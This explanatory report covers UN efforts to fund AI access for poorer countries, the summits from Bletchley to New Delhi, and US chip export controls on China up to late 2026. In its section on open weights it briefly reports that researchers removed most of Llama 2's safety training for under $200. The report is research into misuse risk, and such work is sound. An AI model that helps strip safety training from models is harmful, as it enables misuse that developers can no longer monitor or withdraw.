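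The $3 billion is small for the number of countries that might claim it. The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If they shared the money equally, each would receive about $33 million. At $30,000 per chip, a plausible price for an H100, that would buy about 1,100 chips and leave nothing for buildings, electricity or staff. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import 1,700 such chips a year without a licence, so for the poorest countries money was a tighter limit than American export controls.

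One financing idea was for large technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, they would have to process $6 trillion in transactions to raise $3 billion. The precedent was a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments required passengers to pay that charge, while platforms would be free to refuse. Guterres also suggested bonds backed by donors' future payments, and debt relief for countries that invest the savings in AI.

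At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund and called it "a small price for AI diffusion that benefits all", UN News (2026) reported. The fund still did not exist in July, when, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, he was still promising to present recommendations for it soon.

Donors had committed $8.6 million to a separate UN fund by March 2026, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). That is about 0.3% of Guterres's target, and the money also has to pay for work on digital identity and payment systems, open-source software and cities. One of the fund's tasks for 2026 was to raise travel money for some delegates from developing countries to attend the UN's new AI dialogue.

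The training network has made more progress. It opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with member institutions from 19 countries and organisations, including Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the African Union, according to Fudan University (2026), whose AI governance centre is the Chinese member. Chinese, Indian and Senegalese institutions led nearly two years of preparations. The members plan shared courses and wider access to computing power and data, but at the opening they had only just signed the agreement to begin.

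### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed on 6–7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" recorded by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Participants broadly agreed that AI could help development if countries built capacity as well as gaining access, and that closing the gaps in computing power, data and skills would take sustained investment. They also wanted closer international cooperation and attention to human rights throughout, especially children's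 safety. These points do not commit any government to spend money or restrict AI.

The more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting showed more disagreement. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) records that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. A government's position at the UN may therefore differ from that of its own researchers and civil society. The Scientific Panel presented its first report in Geneva but could not settle the disagreement, because its co-chairs had decided against making policy recommendations to avoid politicising the panel. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

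### From Bletchley to New Delhi

A series of AI summits outside the UN shifted in the same direction. The first, at Bletchley Park in England, was mainly about dangerous models, but by the fourth, in New Delhi, the main subject was access.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | On dangerous models | On access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park**, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Identify risks together and develop policies to match | Welcomes efforts to help developing countries |
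| **Seoul**, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | Supports inclusion and narrower digital divides |
| **Paris**, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or United Kingdom | Supports safe and trustworthy AI in general terms | Makes accessibility a priority and backs public-interest AI projects |
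| **New Delhi**, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom | Voluntary sharing of tools and tests for trustworthy AI | Voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |

None of these texts is binding. Sixteen companies made the most specific promises at the Seoul summit. They pledged not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its severe risks below limits they would set themselves. In Paris, governments dropped the work on shared thresholds.

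The New Delhi declaration "takes note" of the diffusion charter, which is weaker than adopting it. The charter is meant to widen access to basic AI resources, encourage locally useful innovation and make national AI industries more resilient, while respecting national laws. Those laws include American export controls, so the United States could endorse the declaration without changing them. The long list of endorsements shows that diffusion had become a respectable aim, but it is little evidence of what anyone was prepared to give up for it.

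### African and Indian programmes

African ministers adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Its first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is mostly for setting up governance bodies, drafting national strategies and raising money. The main projects are to follow from 2028. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African leaders resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, twenty times Guterres's target. A few months later, Guterres warned in his financing report that several recent AI funding announcements had not clearly identified where the money would come from.

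India has delivered more, largely because it had the money. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, which exceeds the lower end of Guterres's range for all the poorest countries combined. Private data-centre companies bid to supply chips, and the state pays up to 40% of the cost for approved startups, researchers and public bodies. By early 2026 the programme offered about 38,000 chips at an average of roughly 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour each. At that price, 1,000 chips would cost a university about half a million dollars a month. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that received subsidised computing, presented large models for Indian languages at the New Delhi summit.

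The Indian programme spreads the use of chips but not their manufacture, since nearly all of them are foreign designs. It falls within the Diffusion Rule's cap of 50,000 H100s, which India's industry had criticised, but larger private data centres would have exceeded it.

### China's offer

China has presented itself as the main sponsor of the development agenda. After its 2024 resolution, it published *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind" and supports open-source models and shared digital infrastructure. The same week, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

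President Xi Jinping made more concrete promises in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he offered developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather. The training places come to 1,000 a year, or about eight for each of some 130 developing countries, which could make a difference to a small ministry but hardly to a national workforce.

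A Fudan University researcher, writing for the World Internet Conference (2026), reports that China had already held training courses that year for ASEAN, Central Asian and Arab countries, but gives no results. Ng and Chan's *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed the new organisation's founding agreement with China. By November it had 38 founding members, but China had only just become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Participants in a dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised noted that no Western and few African countries had joined, and thought the launch was more for show than a real commitment. Some suggested that China had so far built more capacity abroad by releasing open-weight models than through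 diplomacy.

### Does access spread harm?

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, object that the UN assumes more access to AI is desirable, without asking who profits or whether the technology works in development projects. The Kenyan trial partly supports their doubt, since the owners who most needed good advice did worse with AI. The Digital Cooperation Fund also gives reason for caution, acknowledging that in 2025 governments were introducing digital identity and payment systems faster than the rules to protect their users. Nine countries were applying the UN's safeguards and 16 more had asked for help.

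Defenders of the development agenda can reply that chatbots already reach anyone with an internet connection, so a country without trained regulators suffers the harms anyway. Guterres's minimum package includes training for legislators and officials, and the South Centre asks for the ability to test and verify AI systems. This answers concerns about fraud, discrimination and bad advice well, provided the training is funded along with the chips.

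The development agenda does not address the fear of catastrophic misuse, because a capable regulator in Nairobi cannot stop someone elsewhere from misusing an open model. But it would add little to that danger. The 1,100 chips that a vulnerable country might buy with money from the proposed fund would need more than seven years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. They could run many copies of an open model, but anyone can already rent chips that do the same. The agenda conflicts more sharply with containment over the release of powerful model weights, which the South Centre supports by calling for the promotion of open-source AI.

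### Does aid create dependence?

A country that builds its schools or weather service around one supplier's AI gives that supplier leverage, even if the system is free. In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. It later eased the restrictions on Fable, but in mid-July only selected American organisations could use Mythos, according to Tan's *China wants the world to use its AI* (2026). Tan also notes that Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models the same month Xi promised to share the technology.

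Recipients can protect themselves by using more than one supplier, as some companies already do by combining American and Chinese models. Open weights also help, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a ministry in Dakar has already downloaded. However, the ministry may not get the next version, and it still needs chips to run its copy. Foreign providers can still withdraw hosted services, such as a weather-warning system.

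A pooled UN fund would let countries choose their suppliers instead of taking whatever a donor makes, which is perhaps the best argument for having one. Even so, Guterres's plan for tier 0 countries combines a little local computing power with cloud services, and most of the large cloud companies are American or Chinese. These countries will probably depend on foreign suppliers for some years whatever the UN does, but they can negotiate how easily they could switch between them.

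## What chip controls did to Chinese AI, and the new limits of 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China, the only other country with a large share of the world's computing power. This is the longest test of containment so far, against the country best able to work around it. Washington has changed the limits almost every year, so their effects are hard to measure.

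### From the first controls to the H200

| | What Washington changed | Nvidia's best legal chip for China afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Required licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and very fast links to other chips | H800, an H100 with slower links |
| **October 2023** | Dropped the test of link speed and added one for performance per unit of chip area | H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 |
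| **December 2024** | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | H20 |
| **April 2025** | Required licences for the H20, then agreed to grant them that summer | H20, after a gap of some months |
| **January 2026** | Replaced normal refusal with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP | H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 |

The first rule had a large gap. Nvidia's H800, released in March 2023, calculated as fast as the H100, and Chinese companies could buy it freely for about seven months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also began to require licences for shipments to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains.

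Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's processing power but more memory, so it was better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. The Trump administration blocked sales of the chip to China in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue from them. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying it.

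The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that selling it under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. This was the usual argument for diffusion, applied to the main target of containment. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

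Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of US-approved AI chips to China in one quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At a plausible price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. The repealed Diffusion Rule would have allowed India 50,000 chips of the same processing power over three years.

### How many chips China has

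Nobody outside the Chinese government has a full count of China's chips, and the government may not have one either. Epoch AI puts China's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers at about 15%, but that figure would not include a cluster that its owner kept secret. The CNAS estimate of smuggled chips is even less certain.

Estimates of Chinese chip production also differ widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip factories and their suppliers, forecast roughly 800,000. Its figure included chips assembled from a stockpile of foreign-made parts, which Huawei could not legally replenish.

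Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei made about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and that the figure would fall to 2% in 2027 as Nvidia grew faster. He multiplied Huawei's expected output by the performance of each chip and compared the total with Nvidia's. The forecast depends on Huawei's published plans and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even then Huawei would remain far behind.

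The shortage results partly from limits on chipmaking tools, some of which were imposed before the chip controls. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China since 2019. Limits on finished chips may instead have helped Chinese industry, by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Nvidia said in October 2025 that its share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but few people dispute that Huawei gained buyers.

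### How far behind Chinese models are

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch rated models on a single capability scale, like that of Ho and colleagues, and measured how long it took for the first Chinese model to match an American model's level. The method can understate the gap if developers tune their models to the benchmarks, or if American companies hold back their best models.

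Later reports disagree about whether the gap is shrinking or growing. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described a shrinking gap. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both could be right, because between the two reports Washington restricted overseas computing and American companies began to crack down on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

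A rough calculation suggests that the difference in computing power could account for the whole lag. If two developers use equally good methods, then

lag in years = log(leader's compute / follower's compute) / log(yearly growth in the follower's effective compute),

where effective compute counts both more chips and better methods. Epoch's shares of 75% and 15% give a ratio of five. If training budgets grow fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold, and the lag is log 5 / log 30, or just under six months. If the follower's budget does not grow at all, the lag is log 5 / log 6, or almost eleven months. Epoch's seven months falls between these figures. The calculation is crude, since it uses national totals and no company trains on a whole country's chips.

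It also does not show how much of the fivefold difference comes from export controls. American companies would probably have built more data centres anyway. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, while Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion on capital investments that year alone.

Nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls. No similar country escaped them, and comparing China before and after the controls began in October 2022 is of little use because ChatGPT appeared less than two months later. Almost the entire boom in large language models has happened under the controls. Chinese companies also stockpiled chips before each new rule, and Beijing at times discouraged purchases that Washington allowed.

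### DeepSeek and Moonshot

The best-known evidence against the controls comes from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou whose models matched much of what leading American ones could do. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in 2.79 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training run cost about $5.6 million. That figure excludes salaries, earlier research and failed experiments.

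The efficiency gain was real. A common approximation for training compute is six operations for each active parameter (a weight that the model uses for a given word or word fragment) and each fragment of training text. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Meta had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model five months earlier, more than eleven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, which did at least as well on many tests. Much of the saving came from lower-precision arithmetic and a design that uses only a small part of the model at a time. DeepSeek's engineers also arranged the computation to suit the slow links between H800 chips. However, Meta's model was not the most efficient American one, so the comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage.

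DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that a gap in the 2022 rule had let through, so its success is better evidence of that gap than evidence that chip controls cannot work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In August 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei chips.

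The most direct estimate of how the newest restrictions might affect Chinese AI concerns Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap would grow to twelve months or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Unnamed sources relayed this private expectation, and there is no published calculation behind it. Moonshot might exaggerate the delay to win government help or play it down to reassure investors.

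A late release from Moonshot would also be hard to interpret, because the loss of chips or the loss of distillation could have caused the delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the US government and American AI companies. Overall, the evidence suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese AI by months rather than years, though that estimate is uncertain. The controls did not stop China from building strong models.

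### The dispute over open weights

Most leading Chinese developers have released their models' weights, so delays in China also delay the models that everyone else can download. If the best open models trail the frontier by about seven months, Toner's "adaptation buffer" is roughly that long for the skills that benchmarks measure. Slowing Moonshot would lengthen the buffer, but a ministry in Dakar that relies on free models would also wait longer for better ones.

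The US government had considered restricting open weights in 2024. In July of that year, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which judged open weights by the risks and benefits they add beyond those of closed models and other existing technology, such as search engines. The NTIA found too little evidence of added risk to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act if the risks grew.

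People who worry about misuse point out that the developer of an open model cannot monitor its use or withdraw it after an attack. Safety training offers little protection once the weights are public. In 2023 Palisade Research removed most of it from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The marginal-risk test also has a weakness when releases come in quick succession. Officials judge each model against those already released, so a series of small increases in risk could lead to a very dangerous model without any single release failing the test.

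The main reply is that American restrictions would hand the market to China without removing the danger. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) examined downloads from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found that Chinese developers' new models accounted for about 17% of downloads over the previous year and American developers' for 15.8%. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times while a company may download a model once and serve millions of people. But they do show that developers had a ready alternative to American models.

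China's progress made this reply more persuasive in 2026. It is correct about any American model weaker than the best Chinese open one, because attackers could use the Chinese model anyway. It fails for an American model well ahead of every open alternative, because releasing that model would give attackers something new, and a ban would delay their access until a Chinese developer caught up. A sensible rule would therefore apply only to models stronger than the best open one, and would need constant revision as open models improved. The Diffusion Rule used the same logic when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one.

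### Limits on the models themselves

On 12 June 2026, an order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which went beyond controls on chips and weights by restricting who could use a model. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, until 1 July. Online services usually know their customers' email addresses and payment cards but not their citizenship, so a ban based on nationality is difficult to apply to foreigners alone.

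The order sharply changed American practice. BIS had long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided they cannot download it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Hosted access has an advantage for containment because a government can end it in a day and later restore it. But the order also affected friendly customers who had done nothing wrong, and other governments responded with plans for their own AI. Those plans will take years and will mostly need American chips, so the United States has immediately lost more trust than sales.

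The November rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule also removed its export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. Developers can no longer use the 10^26 training-compute threshold to predict when a model will need a licence. Losing the threshold may matter little, because training compute was a poor way to identify the best models. But a government that acts through individual orders gives companies and their foreign customers little warning.

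On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. In 2020 it had added content-recommendation algorithms to an export-control list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. The 2026 proposal exempts hosted access and technology that is already public. If China adopts it unchanged, a company in Nairobi could still use a Chinese chatbot or run a Chinese model it had downloaded, but unpublished methods and weights would be harder to take abroad.

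New open models are the difficult case because their weights are not public until release. Requiring a licence to publish them would give Beijing control over the main way Chinese AI has spread. Exempting publication would mean the proposal had little effect on the diffusion of models, though it could still stop a foreign company from buying a Chinese laboratory's unpublished work.

### Renting chips from abroad

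Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could legally rent one in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. It narrowed this exception with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of those companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) counts more than 20 countries on the embargo list. Officials review applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its operator needs a licence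 too. Operators that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The limit counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. A cluster of that size would take over ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but it could repeat DeepSeek's V3 run in about five months. The rule makes frontier training much harder but leaves Chinese companies room to train smaller models. It also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or videos. Operators may struggle to check that chips are used only for this purpose, since the same chips can train a language model.

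The rule has a separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS justifies by citing a high risk of diversion there. American companies are exempt, so a Malaysian company needs Washington's permission to import chips that an American competitor nearby can import without it, even if neither has a Chinese customer.

The remote-access rule restricts who may use computing power, whereas the Diffusion Rule's national caps limited how much a country could acquire, whoever used it. The new rule sets no ceiling for Kenya or India. It targets China more precisely and burdens most developing countries much less, but it depends on data-centre operators knowing who ultimately owns their customers. BIS has threatened import restrictions or new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

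Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The inquiry is still open, and much of what is public comes from unnamed officials. Renting out chips in Malaysia was lawful under the Bureau's published position, but moving them to China without a licence would not have been. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the new rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

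### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would address diversion by requiring exported chips to have some way to show whether they had reached a forbidden destination. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose the method, such as electronic location checks or audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so a dishonest owner could prepare for them, and that Commerce would have up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, contrasts the audits with nuclear inspections, which can come at short notice. The criticism is fair, though a location check on every chip could detect diversion between audits.

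The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other embargoed countries. The Senate included it in its defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators removed it that December. Nvidia argued that American customers were not short of chips because of its foreign sales. The law would change little if that is true, but would otherwise help American AI companies at the expense of Chinese ones.

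Supporters of tighter controls again turned to the annual defence bill in 2026, because Congress nearly always passes it. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved separate versions (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Negotiators were still deciding what to include, and the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

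The House has also passed a bill by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. The November rule already does part of this, but an administration can withdraw a rule far more easily than a law, as the end of the Diffusion Rule showed.
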